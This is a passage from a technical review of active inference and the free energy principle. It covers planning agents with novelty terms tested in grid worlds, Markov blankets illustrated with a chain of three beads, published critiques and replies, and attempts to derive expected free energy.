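This agent earned more reward on average than one without the two factors. On a grid where the shortest route crossed unreliable cells, the full agent took the safe detour every time and earned an average reward of 1.00 over 100 episodes, compared with 0.22 for the other agent. In the door-and-key puzzle, the full agent averaged 0.92 over 200 episodes and the other averaged 0.82.

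*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) takes a different approach that does not use expected free energy. It treats action as the problem of predicting the agent's future sensations and applies standard variational methods.

### Corrections to the objective

Goals create a further problem for message passing. If an agent takes success as given and infers what led to it, it can explain success by good luck as easily as by good decisions. A plan to walk across thin ice then looks fine, because the agent infers that the ice held. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) describes active inference and other planning methods as minimising the same variational free energy with different entropy terms added.

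Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, combine the correction for luck with the terms for expected free energy. Their agent minimises

F + Σ [ H(a|s⁻) − H(s|s⁻, a) + 2H(o|s, θ) − H(o|s) ]

where the sum runs over future steps, s⁻ is the previous state and θ stands for unknown features of the environment, such as the layout of a maze. F is the variational free energy of the model with preferences included. The first entropy is the correction for luck. The second encourages a spread of reachable states, as the risk term does. The last two together equal the ambiguity, H(o|s, θ), minus the novelty, H(o|s) − H(o|s, θ).

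They tested the terms by adding them in stages, over 1,000 episodes in each of three small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes and can switch on a scan that sharpens all later observations. In RockSample, it can check whether a rock is valuable before collecting it, but each check gives a single noisy reading. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hazards that it can locate only from nearby clues.

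| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message passing | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With the correction for luck | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With the term for reachable states as well | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| 2025 scheme with the correction for luck | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All terms, including novelty | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

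The 2025 scheme does well in Frozen Lake because scanning permanently reduces ambiguity, and the scheme can detect that reduction. It has no novelty term, so in RockSample it assigns no value to checking the rocks and goes straight to the exit for a reward of 1, as the simpler methods do. The full method checks the rocks and collects 98.7% of the good ones.

This shows that novelty matters for planners of this type, but not that every planner needs a bonus for information. An agent that could plan "collect the rock if the reading is good" would have a reason to check for the reward alone. The method's calculation usually settles within 150 rounds of messages, each taking about as much computation as a round of ordinary message passing. However, it is not guaranteed to settle, and the researchers had to tune a damping parameter by hand for each environment.

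In these tests, the unknown θ was one of a short list of possible layouts, 8 in RockSample and 25 in Wumpus World. Models in which the agent instead learns probabilities from counts usually treat beliefs about parameters as independent of beliefs about states and observations, to keep the arithmetic simple. Waldeck (2026) points out in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* that this assumption makes novelty exactly zero, because an imagined observation can then never change a belief about a parameter. Waldeck instead gives each future step its own copy of the parameter beliefs, frozen at their current values, so that the agent can work out what it would learn from each imagined observation.

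Waldeck tested this in two mazes. In the first, the agent had to learn which places gave reliable observations, and it reached the goal in about 96 of 100 episodes. When Waldeck removed the novelty terms but kept the penalty for ambiguity, the agent never reached the goal. Every unvisited place looked maximally ambiguous, so it spent its time bumping into a wall next to the start. In the second maze, the agent could gamble on a route that worked half the time or try a detour whose transitions it did not know. It took the detour in all 300 episodes, while a planner driven only by preferences gambled every time and reached the goal in 146.

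In the second maze, removing the novelty term made no difference as long as the term for reachable states remained, because that term also drew the agent towards the unfamiliar route. An agent that scored all 16,384 seven-step policies also took the detour, in all 100 episodes, so the shortcut did not change the behaviour in this maze. Waldeck also notes that the advantage depends on the task. The agent has to be able to survive exploring, the unknown region has to be small enough for it to finish exploring, and what it learns has to change its route.

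The same approach extends to continuous quantities. In *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent*, Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten (2025) simulated a robot that had to reach a target without knowing how its controls affected its movement. Messages passed back from later steps set intermediate goals, so the robot only had to solve one-step problems. Its score combined distance from the goal with the information each action would give about the robot's dynamics. A conventional controller that used the same learning method but gave no weight to information drove at full power and arrived sooner, then struggled to stop on the target. The active inference robot made small movements until it had learned their effects, and it arrived later but ended up closer to the target.

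## Steady-state densities and the reading of dynamics as belief updating

The planners in the previous section minimise free energy because someone programmed them to. According to the broader free energy principle, anything that lasts and stays distinct from its surroundings will look as if it were doing the same. The argument comes from the physics of noisy systems and does not rely on premises about brains or goals.

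### A landscape of surprisal

Friston and colleagues start their 2022 account of the principle from an equation for how the state *x* of a system changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here *x* lists the variables of a thing and its surroundings. The flow f(x) gives the direction and speed at which the system tends to move from each state, and ω is random noise. The noise makes a single run unpredictable, but the spread of many runs can be predicted. If a million copies of the system start from the same state, they drift apart. For many systems, the cloud of copies eventually settles into a fixed shape, called the steady-state density p(x), even though each copy keeps moving.

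The argument requires a density that stays constant over time because the density defines the boundary between a thing and its surroundings. If the density kept changing, that boundary might last only an instant.

Every state now has a surprisal, ℑ(x) = −ln p(x). States that the system visits often lie in valleys and rare ones lie on high ground. At steady state, the flow splits into two parts:

f(x) = −Γ∇ℑ(x) + Q∇ℑ(x)

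Γ is the strength of the noise, ∇ℑ is the slope of the landscape, and Q is an antisymmetric matrix, one that equals minus its own transpose. The first part runs downhill and offsets the noise, which would otherwise scatter the copies ever more widely. The second part, the solenoidal flow, circulates along the contours, so it moves the system about without changing its surprisal. (If Γ or Q varies from place to place, the formula may need a correction term.)

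Two variables that follow dx/dt = −x + cy and dy/dt = −y − cx, with equal and independent noise on each, have the same round bell curve as their steady-state density for every value of *c*. When *c* is zero, the system jitters about the centre, but when *c* is 10, it circles the centre rapidly. The density alone therefore doesn't determine how the system moves. A system without circulation is at equilibrium in the physicist's sense, and living things are not at equilibrium.

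The downhill part already contains an early form of the principle, since any system with a steady state tends to move towards states of low surprisal. But those states have low surprisal because the system tends to end up in them. Friston and colleagues themselves call the principle "(almost) tautological". Any substance it has must come from the next step, which divides the system in two.

### Drawing the boundary

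A Markov blanket, made up of sensory states *s* and active states *a*, separates external states η from internal states μ. In a single cell, Friston and colleagues treat the cell's interior as the internal states, its membrane as the sensory states, and the protein filaments under the membrane that move it as the active states.

The disputes below depend on the difference between two conditions. The first, on the flow, is that external and internal states do not directly affect each other, external states do not directly affect active states, and internal states do not directly affect sensory states. The second, on the density, is that external and internal states are conditionally independent given the blanket states. For Gaussian densities, the second condition holds exactly when the entry linking η and μ in the inverse covariance matrix is zero.

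If the density condition holds, each blanket state has a corresponding most likely internal state and a distribution over external states. The most likely internal state can then be used to label that distribution. Friston and colleagues describe this internal state as encoding a belief about the outside, and its movement as belief updating. The labelling works only if different sensory states go with different internal states, which requires enough internal variables. Friston and colleagues therefore restrict the principle to things that are large enough and have a non-trivial interior.

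### Three beads between two walls

Three variables are enough to show the whole construction:

dη = (−2η + b) dt + √2 dW₁

db = (η − 2b + m) dt + √2 dW₂

dm = (b − 2m) dt + √2 dW₃

The dW terms are independent noise terms. These equations describe three beads in a warm, thick fluid, connected in a line between two walls by four equal springs. Each variable is a bead's displacement from its rest position. The left bead (η) is the outside, the middle bead (*b*) is the blanket, and the right bead (*m*) is the inside.

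The steady-state density is Gaussian, with surprisal η² + b² + m² − ηb − bm plus a constant. The surprisal has no ηm term, so the blanket condition holds. The outer beads have a correlation of one third because both are coupled to the middle bead, but they are uncorrelated once its position, *b*, is known. Given *b*, each outer bead has mean b/2 and variance 1/2.

If the middle bead is at 2, the right bead's most likely position is 1, and the posterior over the left bead is a bell curve centred on 1 with variance 1/2. For every value of *b*, the right bead's most likely position equals the centre of the posterior over the left bead. The free-energy principle describes this match as the inside having inferred the outside.

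That description is accurate, but it works equally well in reverse, with the left bead inferring the right one. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that, in the general case, one could swap the labels "inside" and "outside" and give the same account. They see this as a kind of synchrony in which each side tracks the other. The beads also have no goal, unless their resting positions count as one. Active inference does interpret the steady-state density as an agent's preferences, but that is a further step. The chain has no circulating flow, so it is an equilibrium system.

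### Three ways of settling down

At least three things in this example could count as "minimising", and they are easy to run together.

The distribution of copies approaches the steady state. If a million chains start with every bead pulled far to the right, the slowest-decaying part of their displacement halves about every 1.2 units of time, and the KL divergence of the current density from the steady-state density keeps falling. Ink spreading through a glass of water behaves the same way. The distribution is over copies of the whole system, and no part of the system has to represent any other part.

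A single chain also tracks its most likely state. If someone holds the middle bead at 2, the right bead drifts towards 1, halving the average gap every 0.35 units of time, and then fluctuates around that point with a standard deviation of 0.71. The left bead responds to the middle bead in the same way and at the same speed. Friston and colleagues describe a general version of this, in which internal and active states move quickly towards their most likely values, and those values shift more slowly as the sensory states change.

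Inference in the statistician's sense is different again. The observation stays fixed, the agent starts with a poor belief, and the divergence between that belief and the posterior shrinks, as it did for the patient with the positive test. This does not happen in the chain, because the right bead's most likely position is by definition a function of *b*. If the middle bead jumps from 0 to 2, the encoded belief jumps with it, before the right bead has moved, so the belief is never wrong and never needs correcting.

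### Setting the divergence to zero

The general argument has the same feature by design. Friston and colleagues define the belief encoded by the most likely internal state as the true conditional distribution over external states. The divergence term in the free energy is then zero, so the free energy equals the surprisal of the thing's own states.

Fixing the divergence at zero simplifies the mathematics, but it removes what made variational free energy useful. Statistical inference lowers free energy by reducing the divergence, whereas here only the surprisal can change. A downhill flow on "free energy" is then the same downhill flow on surprisal that the steady state already guaranteed. Friston and colleagues see the problem and ask whether the talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing".

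Their answer goes through Bayesian filtering, a family of methods that engineers use to track something they cannot observe directly, such as the position of an aircraft from noisy radar. A filter alternates between predicting where the aircraft will be and correcting the prediction when a new reading arrives. To make the connection, Friston and colleagues describe each variable by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on, as in the reflex models. A single point in these coordinates fixes a short stretch of path, and paths have surprisals just as states do. The most likely internal path then obeys

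dμ/dt = Dμ − ∇F

where μ now stands for a whole set of positions and rates of change. The operator D replaces each position with its velocity, each velocity with its acceleration and so on. The first term carries the estimate forward and the second corrects it, which is the form of a generalised Bayesian filter. The extended Kalman filter, a standard tool of navigation, is a special case.

This improves on the beads, since a filter follows a moving target and its estimate reflects the recent past. However, the derivation assumes smooth noise and approximates the flow as linear over a short interval. To include action, it also needs the active and internal paths to be independent of the external ones given the sensory path. Friston and colleagues meet this condition by considering "precise particles", whose own states are almost free of noise. They suggest that living things are of this kind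 because they are large enough for random fluctuations to average out.

The derivation also leaves no room for a false model. An engineer's filter can lose track of the aircraft because the engineer gave it a bad model, but the filter in the derivation has the actual flow of the external and sensory states as its model, and its belief is by definition the true conditional distribution. That belief cannot be wrong in the way that the patient in the opening example could be wrong about how common the disease was. Friston and colleagues drop this assumption when they simulate an agent. They note that the predator-and-prey model behind the handwriting arm does not describe the true external states, which are joint positions obeying Newton's laws. The simulations thus show that an agent with a false model can behave well, but they are not instances of the derivation.

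### The free energy lemma

In an earlier version of the argument, *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston did try to prove that belief and posterior coincide. According to its central step, the free energy lemma, internal states parameterise a belief about external states, and internal and active states flow down the free energy of that belief. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai checked each step of the argument and tested it on linear systems, where they could calculate the steady state exactly.

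They found that neither blanket condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four variables, one of each kind, and every coupling that the flow condition allows has a strength of −2/3. The external and internal variables are not directly coupled, but at steady state they still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the blanket is accounted for, because influences travel round the loop and build up over time. In another counterexample, the external and internal variables influence each other directly, but the couplings happen to balance so that the density condition still holds.

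They showed that the kind of belief the lemma requires need not exist, even when both conditions hold. When it does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the posterior.

The beads show why. The right bead already flows down the surprisal of its own position and the middle bead's. For it to flow down free energy as well, the divergence between belief and posterior must not change when the right bead moves. The posterior over the left bead is centred on b/2 wherever the right bead is, so a belief whose centre moved with the right bead would get closer to the posterior or further from it. Only beliefs whose centre does not depend on the right bead's position meet the condition. A belief that centres the left bead on 5, with a variance of 1/2, meets it even though this belief is 25 nats from the posterior when the middle bead is at 0.

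Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to the critique while it was still a preprint. They accepted several of its observations but denied that any undermines the principle. On the blanket, they said the principle applies only where both conditions hold, which the early papers had not made explicit. To ensure that both hold, they excluded circulating flow that couples the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones.

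Biehl and colleagues show that under a stricter exclusion, which the 2013 paper used, the four kinds of state form a chain in which sensory states influence internal states only through active states. They question whether the names still fit. The reply presents the same chain as a simple cell-like arrangement that may be very common where forces act over short distances.

Friston and colleagues argued in their reply that the size of the divergence between belief and posterior does not matter. If the divergence is the same everywhere, free energy and surprisal have the same slopes, so the motion is the same. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. Their argument defends the equation of motion but not its interpretation as belief updating. For example, if the right bead's most likely position encodes a belief that places the left bead five units further along than the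 posterior does, the divergence is 25 nats for every position of the middle bead. The slopes then match exactly, even though the belief is always badly wrong.

The reply also says that the belief is encoded by the average internal state given the blanket, not by the internal state at any given moment. Friston had adopted this version in a 2019 monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*. The reply compares the averaging to how neuroscientists average a brain's responses over many trials to find a pattern. Biehl and colleagues regard this version as a different theory, to which their counterexamples do not apply. But they object that the average internal state is a function of the blanket, so the blanket itself could be said to encode the belief with at least as much justification as the interior.

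The table shows how much this matters for the beads. It compares four beliefs about the left bead with the posterior given the middle bead, averaging over the steady state.

| Basis of the belief | Mean | Variance | Average divergence from the posterior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely position of the right bead, given the middle one | b/2 | 1/2 | 0.00 |
| Actual position of the right bead, using Bayes' rule | m/3 | 2/3 | 0.19 |
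| No information (the prior) | 0 | 3/4 | 0.30 |
| Actual position of the right bead, taken at face value | m | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The first row gives the belief that the theory attributes to the internal states. The last row gives the result of applying the same code to the right bead's actual position, and it is worse than ignoring the bead. The noise in this example is large, and the rows would be closer together if the internal states were "precise". In a noisy system, though, the perfect inference comes from the average internal state, and the actual state may seldom be near that average.

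### How often the conditions hold

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) asked how common suitable systems are and how much we can learn about them from the principle. They studied linear systems with weak couplings, the simplest that can show the required behaviour, reasoning that stronger or non-linear couplings would usually make the principle harder to apply.

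An exact blanket is rare in these systems, because a small dependence between inside and outside remains whenever sensory or active states drive both. With all the relevant couplings at 0.1, Aguilera and colleagues' formula gives a leftover correlation of about 0.005, so the blanket holds approximately when couplings are very weak. The requirement on circulating flow is harder to meet. The circulation that crosses the boundary disappears only if the inside, the blanket and the outside affect one another symmetrically. Aguilera and colleagues point out that organisms depend on asymmetry, for example to take in some substances and expel others. The bead example works so neatly because the beads do affect one another symmetrically.

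Their second objection would apply even if suitable systems were common. The argument replaces the average flow of the internal states with the flow of the average internal state, which is a different quantity. When the middle bead is at 2, the right bead is at 1 on average, where the pulls of its two springs cancel, so its average flow is zero. The free-energy slope therefore gives a rate of zero. But the middle bead is moving back to the centre at an average of −2 units per unit of time, so the right bead's most likely position is falling at a rate of 1.

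Aguilera and colleagues attribute the error to ignoring the system's history. The average flow is taken over every occasion on which the blanket was in a given state, regardless of how the system got there, but a particular system's next movement depends on where it has just been. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. They compare the principle to the statement that a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average, which may be true but is little help in predicting what any one animal will do next.

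The replies conceded a good deal. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about the flow of the most likely state, but accuse the critics of misreading surprisal, free energy and their slopes. Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, examines how different kinds of circulation rotate the set of states a linear system moves towards. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) calls the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectures that a version of it based on paths would restore its explanatory power.

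To address whether blankets are rare, Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when missing couplings produce a blanket in systems with bell-curve densities. The blanket is guaranteed if there is no circulation between different variables. Otherwise, certain products of circulation and correlation must be zero. They argue that this becomes likely in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, because most entries in the relevant matrices are then zero, and two long lists of mostly zeros rarely have a non-zero entry in the same place. Whether blankets are rare therefore depends on which systems one expects to meet. This is a fair reply to the first objection, but Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to check whether realistic systems meet the conditions, and their result does not address the problem of lost history.

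### From states to paths

The path-based version requires the internal path over an interval, rather than the internal state at one moment, to be independent of the external path, given the blanket's path and the starting states. Friston and colleagues show that this follows from the flow condition, provided the noises are independent. If no variable responds to both internal and external states, the two sides can be connected only through the blanket's path. The result does not need a steady state, symmetrical couplings or a ban on circulation, so it avoids most of the trouble with counterexamples.

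A system can have either kind of blanket without the other. The four-variable system with couplings of −2/3 has a blanket in its paths but not in its steady-state density, while the chain of beads has one in its steady-state density but not in its paths. Both outer beads affect the middle bead's motion. If the middle bead lurches to the right while the left bead is pulling it to the left, the right bead is probably pulling it hard to the right. Knowing the middle bead's path therefore makes the outer beads dependent. Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a collider. The chain would need separate sensory and active beads to have a blanket in its paths.

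Paths also preserve history, and a precise particle's internal path follows from its sensory path with almost no uncertainty. This answers the objection of Aguilera and colleagues for such particles. But the condition is now very easy to satisfy. Two people who know each other only by letter meet it, with the letters as their blanket, as long as chance events affect them separately. Friston and colleagues accept this breadth and treat the independence of paths as necessary and sufficient for something to exist as a distinct thing. Because the condition is so weak, we can infer little from it about what the thing will do. They also argue from path densities that precise particles appear to plan, but that argument relies on expected free energy and requires further assumptions.

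### Boundaries that move

All these versions begin with a fixed list of variables and label each one internal, external or part of the blanket. Organisms are awkward to describe this way because they move and replace their matter. If the variables are the positions of molecules, a food molecule labelled external can become part of the animal within a day. If they are concentrations at fixed points in space, a swimming bacterium soon moves away from the points labelled internal. Cell division is also a problem, because it turns one interior into two.

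The usual solution is to define the variables relative to the body, so that "inside" means whatever lies within the boundary at the time. The boundary then depends on the state of the system, which can itself create a statistical dependence between the two sides. Friston and colleagues require the density to stay constant only over the timescale on which the system exists. That helps with slow change such as ageing, but it doesn't determine which variables the density should describe.

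Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, examined this question in a system that does all of these things, the Gray–Scott model. The model has two chemicals, a substrate that flows in everywhere and an activator that consumes the substrate to make more of itself. For some settings, the activator gathers into round spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. Substrate flows into every spot and activator flows out. Pearson simulated the spots on a grid of about a million points, located each spot again in every frame, and recorded 96,315 cases in one long run. Pearson tested whether the average activator level in a spot's core was independent of the level in a ring just outside it, given the state of the boundary.

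Pearson's main candidate for the blanket was the net flow of the two chemicals across the spot's edge. It failed, since accounting for the flow only moved the correlation between core and ring from −0.24 to −0.19. On a measure that also detects non-linear dependence, accounting for the flow increased the dependence from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. Pearson attributes this to diffusion across an edge depending on the difference between the two sides, which makes the flow a collider, like the path of the middle bead. The concentrations at the edge did better, but accounting for them removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

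A thick blanket worked. Pearson took a band of the fluid around each spot, which has a radius of about 21 pixels, and measured the dependence between the core and a shell beyond the band, given the flow and the averages of both chemicals in the band. As a control, Pearson repeated this for discs of equal size where there was no spot.

| Width of the band (pixels) | None (flow only) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
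|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Dependence for empty discs (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

Values below zero are estimation error. A band about one radius thick separates a spot from the rest of the fluid, which agrees with Heins and Da Costa's argument that local interactions tend to produce blankets. But a thinner band also separates a disc with no organism in it, so the blanket comes from the fluid and does not identify the spots as things.

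The test reduces the inside and the outside to one average each and looks at single moments, so it does not test the path version. The chemistry has no noise, whereas the theory assumes some. Pearson tried a handful of candidate blankets, so some other thin boundary might still work. However, another way of locating the spots and 1,000 separate runs gave the same overall result.

Pearson also computed a variational free energy for the spots, treating the ring outside as the hidden state, the flow across the edge as the observation and the core as the carrier of the belief. Averaged over 689 divisions, this free energy rose as a spot approached division, fell afterwards and rose again in the daughters, as one might hope to see in a living thing. It followed almost the same curve as a much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile (correlation 0.93). The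 equations that govern the spots contain no term for the core's average, the ring's average or the flow across the edge.

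## Whether expected free energy follows from free-energy minimisation

The physics of blankets and steady states concerns variational free energy, but the planners in the door and maze examples score their policies by expected free energy. If the free energy principle is to explain planning, someone has to derive the planners' score from it. Friston and others tried in 2015 with an argument by contradiction, which Millidge and colleagues reconstruct in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*

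An agent's beliefs about which policies it will follow drive its choices. According to the free-energy principle, every state of the agent changes so as to minimise free energy, including the states that encode those beliefs. If the agent expected to follow policies that would raise its free energy, it would follow them, and so it would not minimise free energy. The only consistent belief is therefore that it will choose policies that minimise its future free energy.

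The contradiction arises only for an agent that has beliefs about policies. The cold animal in the reflex example has no beliefs about what it will do next, so it cannot contradict the principle in this way. Even for an agent that plans, the argument leaves open which quantity counts as the free energy of a future that has not happened yet. The literature took it to be expected free energy. (Another line of argument starts from the steady-state density and gets there through a Gibbs free energy, but as Millidge and colleagues point out, that quantity then needs a justification of its own.)

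### Two candidates

Millidge and colleagues ask what a free energy of the future would need in order to do the job of the present one. It should measure the gap between the agent's belief after an observation and its model, so that minimising it improves the belief. It should also bound surprisal from above, because surprisal is what the principle requires a system to keep low. They propose the free energy of the future, or FEF:

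FEF(π) = E[ ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

This is variational free energy under the goal-biased model p̃, averaged over the observations the agent predicts. (Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković had proposed an equivalent quantity in 2018, the "predicted free energy".) Expected free energy looks almost the same:

G(π) = E[ ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

FEF contains the belief the agent would hold after the observation, and G contains the belief it holds before. The difference between them is the average of ln q(s|o, π) − ln q(s|π), which is the information gain. So for any choice of p̃,

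G(π) = FEF(π) − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information bonus is built into the definition of expected free energy and does not come from extending variational inference into the future.

The subtraction also changes what the score bounds. Splitting p̃(o, s) into p̃(o) × p̃(s|o) gives

FEF(π) = −E[ ln p̃(o) ] + E[ KL( q(s|o, π) ‖ p̃(s|o) ) ]

The first term is the expected surprisal of the outcomes under the agent's preferences. The KL term cannot be negative, so FEF is an upper bound on expected surprisal. G is higher than expected surprisal only if the KL term, which measures the error in the agent's beliefs, exceeds the information gain. That can happen early on, while inference is still poor. Once the beliefs are accurate, G is a lower bound on expected surprisal, the quantity it was meant to control, and the gap is larger for more informative policies.

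If the agent at the two doors liked cues slightly less, at 0.08 each, and the blank wall slightly more, at 0.14, looking would have an expected surprisal of 2.53 nats and waiting 1.97. Expected free energy would still be lower for looking (1.83 nats) than for waiting (1.97), so an agent that minimised it would look, even though looking has the higher expected surprisal.

A defender can reply that the loss is temporary. As the agent learns, the information gain shrinks towards zero, the gap closes, and what the agent has learned helps it reach preferred outcomes later. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical reason for the bonus. But it is also the usual reason for adding a curiosity bonus in reinforcement learning, and supporters of active inference had presented their score as needing no such addition.

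Attempts to recover G as an upper bound have not worked either. One attempt applies the standard bounding argument using the belief before the observation. This gives the right formula, but averages it as if observations and hidden states were independent. Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis derives FEF and then replaces the belief after the observation with the belief before it. Each assumption leads to G but also makes the information gain zero, because an observation that is independent of the hidden state, or that leaves the belief unchanged, carries no information.

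### Whether the upper bound discourages exploration

Millidge and colleagues also claim that FEF actively discourages exploration. To show this, they split the goal-biased model into a biased likelihood p̃(o|s) and the agent's own prediction q(s|π), which gives

FEF(π) = −E[ ln p̃(o|s) ] + information gain

The plus sign makes the agent appear to pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible. However, the paper's adjacent formula for G uses a different split, into preferred outcomes p_C(o) and the agent's posterior q(s|o, π). If FEF uses that split too, its KL term is zero, leaving only expected surprisal, as the paper's appendix shows. The table applies both scores to looking at the cue and to waiting, under three goal-biased models.

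| Goal-biased model | FEF, looking | FEF, waiting | G, looking | G, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences over outcomes, with the agent's own posterior | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Preferences over outcomes, with outcomes independent of the hidden state | 3.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| No preference about where the food is, with the true likelihood | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two scores for looking differ by 0.69 in every row, as they must. In the top row, the model from the two-door example, FEF scores looking and waiting equally, and G scores looking better. In the other rows, FEF scores looking worse than waiting, and G scores them equally. In the bottom row, FEF is the risk over states plus the whole entropy of the predicted observations, so a perfect cue worsens a policy's score just because the agent can't predict what the cue will show.

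The claim about discouraging exploration is therefore right for some goal-biased models, but not for the one behind the usual form of G. Still, there is no row in which FEF rewards looking.

Minimising expected surprisal over two steps can favour looking first because of its later benefit. If the agent can plan to look and then open whichever door the cue indicates, the expected surprisal over the two steps is 2.30 + 0.51 = 2.81, compared with 3.71 for waiting and then opening the left door. Models that score each step separately do not capture this advantage. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled account of exploration will need to link time steps and include learning, which they leave to later work.

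### Matching a desired future

Their own alternative starts from a different premise, that an agent should make the future it predicts resemble the future it desires. They measure the mismatch by

KL( q(o, s|π) ‖ p̃(o, s) )

and call it the free energy of the expected future. With preferences over outcomes and exact posteriors, it equals expected free energy minus ambiguity. It therefore keeps the information gain, and Millidge and colleagues describe the subtracted ambiguity as a further exploratory term, which draws the agent towards states whose observations are hard to predict.

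Taking away the ambiguity leaves only the risk. Expected free energy gives the coin-toss cue a score of 2.30, the same as waiting. The new score gives it 1.61, the same as a perfect cue, because both cues produce the same spread of readings. An agent using the new score would therefore be as willing to consult a random cue as a perfect one.

Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, bases a general classification of exploration objectives on the distinction between "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. An evidence objective such as expected surprisal favours the most preferred outcome, so certain food scores better than the box from the planning section, with an expected surprisal of 0.51 against 1.23. The box scores better under a divergence objective, which rewards matching the whole preference distribution.

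Millidge and colleagues suggest that the principle might require the divergence version. Once an observation has arrived, the divergence reduces to variational free energy, provided the agent does not prefer the present to be different. A single objective could then serve both perception and planning, which is not true of G. But FEF is an average of variational free energies and reduces in the same way, so this property does not single out the divergence. Millidge and colleagues leave open which quantity, if any, the principle requires. They also analyse only discrete time and allow that the continuous-time theory may contain a connection they have missed.

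### A derivation from the physics of paths

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, propose such a connection. They call any thing with a blanket a particle, and its active and internal states together its autonomous states. Let α be the path of the autonomous states, η the path of the external states and *s* the path of the sensory states (not the hidden state of the planning models). They show that under certain conditions

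−ln p(α) = E[ ln p(η|α) − ln p(η, s) ]

The average is over the external and sensory paths that accompany α. The right-hand side has the same form as G(π), with the autonomous path in place of the policy, the external path in place of the hidden state, and the ordinary probability of external and sensory paths in place of the goal-biased model. The right-hand side can be written as expected cost minus information gain, or as risk plus ambiguity.

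The proof is short. The product rule gives, for any such paths,

−ln p(α) = E[ ln p(η|α) − ln p(η, s) ] + E[ ln p(s|η, α) − ln p(α|η, s) ]

If the particle has no noise of its own, the external and autonomous paths determine the sensory path, and the external and sensory paths determine the autonomous one. The two terms in the last bracket then have the same minimal uncertainty and cancel.

The full argument, including its interpretation as inference, makes these assumptions:

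- The system follows dx/dt = f(x) + ω, with a flow f that does not change over the period in question.
- The noise ω is smooth, Gaussian and stationary. It does not depend on the system's state, and it is independent across external, sensory, active and internal states.
- The flow is close enough to linear over short times for a position and its rates of change to describe a path.
- Internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket.
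- Different blanket paths go with different most likely internal paths, so that an internal path can label a belief about the outside. For non-linear systems, Friston and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no proof.
- The particle has active states, without which nobody outside could observe any effect of its supposed inferences.
- The particle is of the almost noise-free, "precise" kind described earlier, although the outside may be noisy. Here Friston and colleagues call it conservative.

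The equation itself depends mainly on the vanishing noise, while the assumption about labels matters for the talk of beliefs.

A toy example, with days in place of paths, shows that even a very simple system can satisfy the equation. The wind blows from the north on 40% of days, from the east on 40% and from the west on 20%. Its direction determines the pressure on a shutter's slats, and the shutter opens only in a west wind. Being open has a probability of 0.2 and a surprisal of 1.61 nats. Its expected cost is also 1.61, since the west-wind pressure has a probability of 0.2, and its information gain is zero, since an open shutter already implies a west wind. Being shut has a surprisal of 0.22. Its expected cost is 0.92, and its information gain is 0.69 because a shut shutter leaves north and east equally likely, and the pressure on the slats distinguishes them. The shutter is usually in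 the state with the lower expected cost and higher information gain, although it has no preference for familiar sensations and no curiosity about the wind.

The equation holds exactly, even though the shutter makes no comparisons. Its "preferences" are just the frequencies of the winds, so whatever it usually does counts as pursuing them. A planner scores a policy by what the policy would bring about, but the average here includes the causes of an autonomous path as well as its effects, such as the north or east wind that shuts the shutter.

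Friston and colleagues ask whether free-energy minimisation explains a particle's internal dynamics or describes them. They answer that the blanket hides those dynamics, so one can only say that it "looks as if" they infer external paths. On this basis, a modeller can write down the sensory paths typical of a particle and solve for its most likely behaviour, but cannot conclude that the particle represents alternatives or computes a score for each.

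The derivation also gives no grounds for choosing between expected free energy and the divergence of Millidge and colleagues, because the two scores differ only by the ambiguity, which is constant when the sensory states have no noise. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for conservative particles. They keep it in applications so that an agent will seek out unambiguous situations and so behave like a conservative particle. They also suggest counting a particle with noisy senses as conservative by treating the noise as a fast external state. But the coin-toss cue then becomes informative, because its reading reveals how the coin fell.

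### Strange particles

A conservative particle also moves down the slope of variational free energy from moment to moment. Friston and colleagues compare this to a thermostat. To get closer to planning, they add the condition that active states influence internal states only through their sensory effects. In a particle that meets this condition, called a strange particle, the internal states have to infer the particle's actions along with the other hidden causes. The simulated agent in the force-matching task likewise had to infer from touch and proprioception how hard it was pressing.

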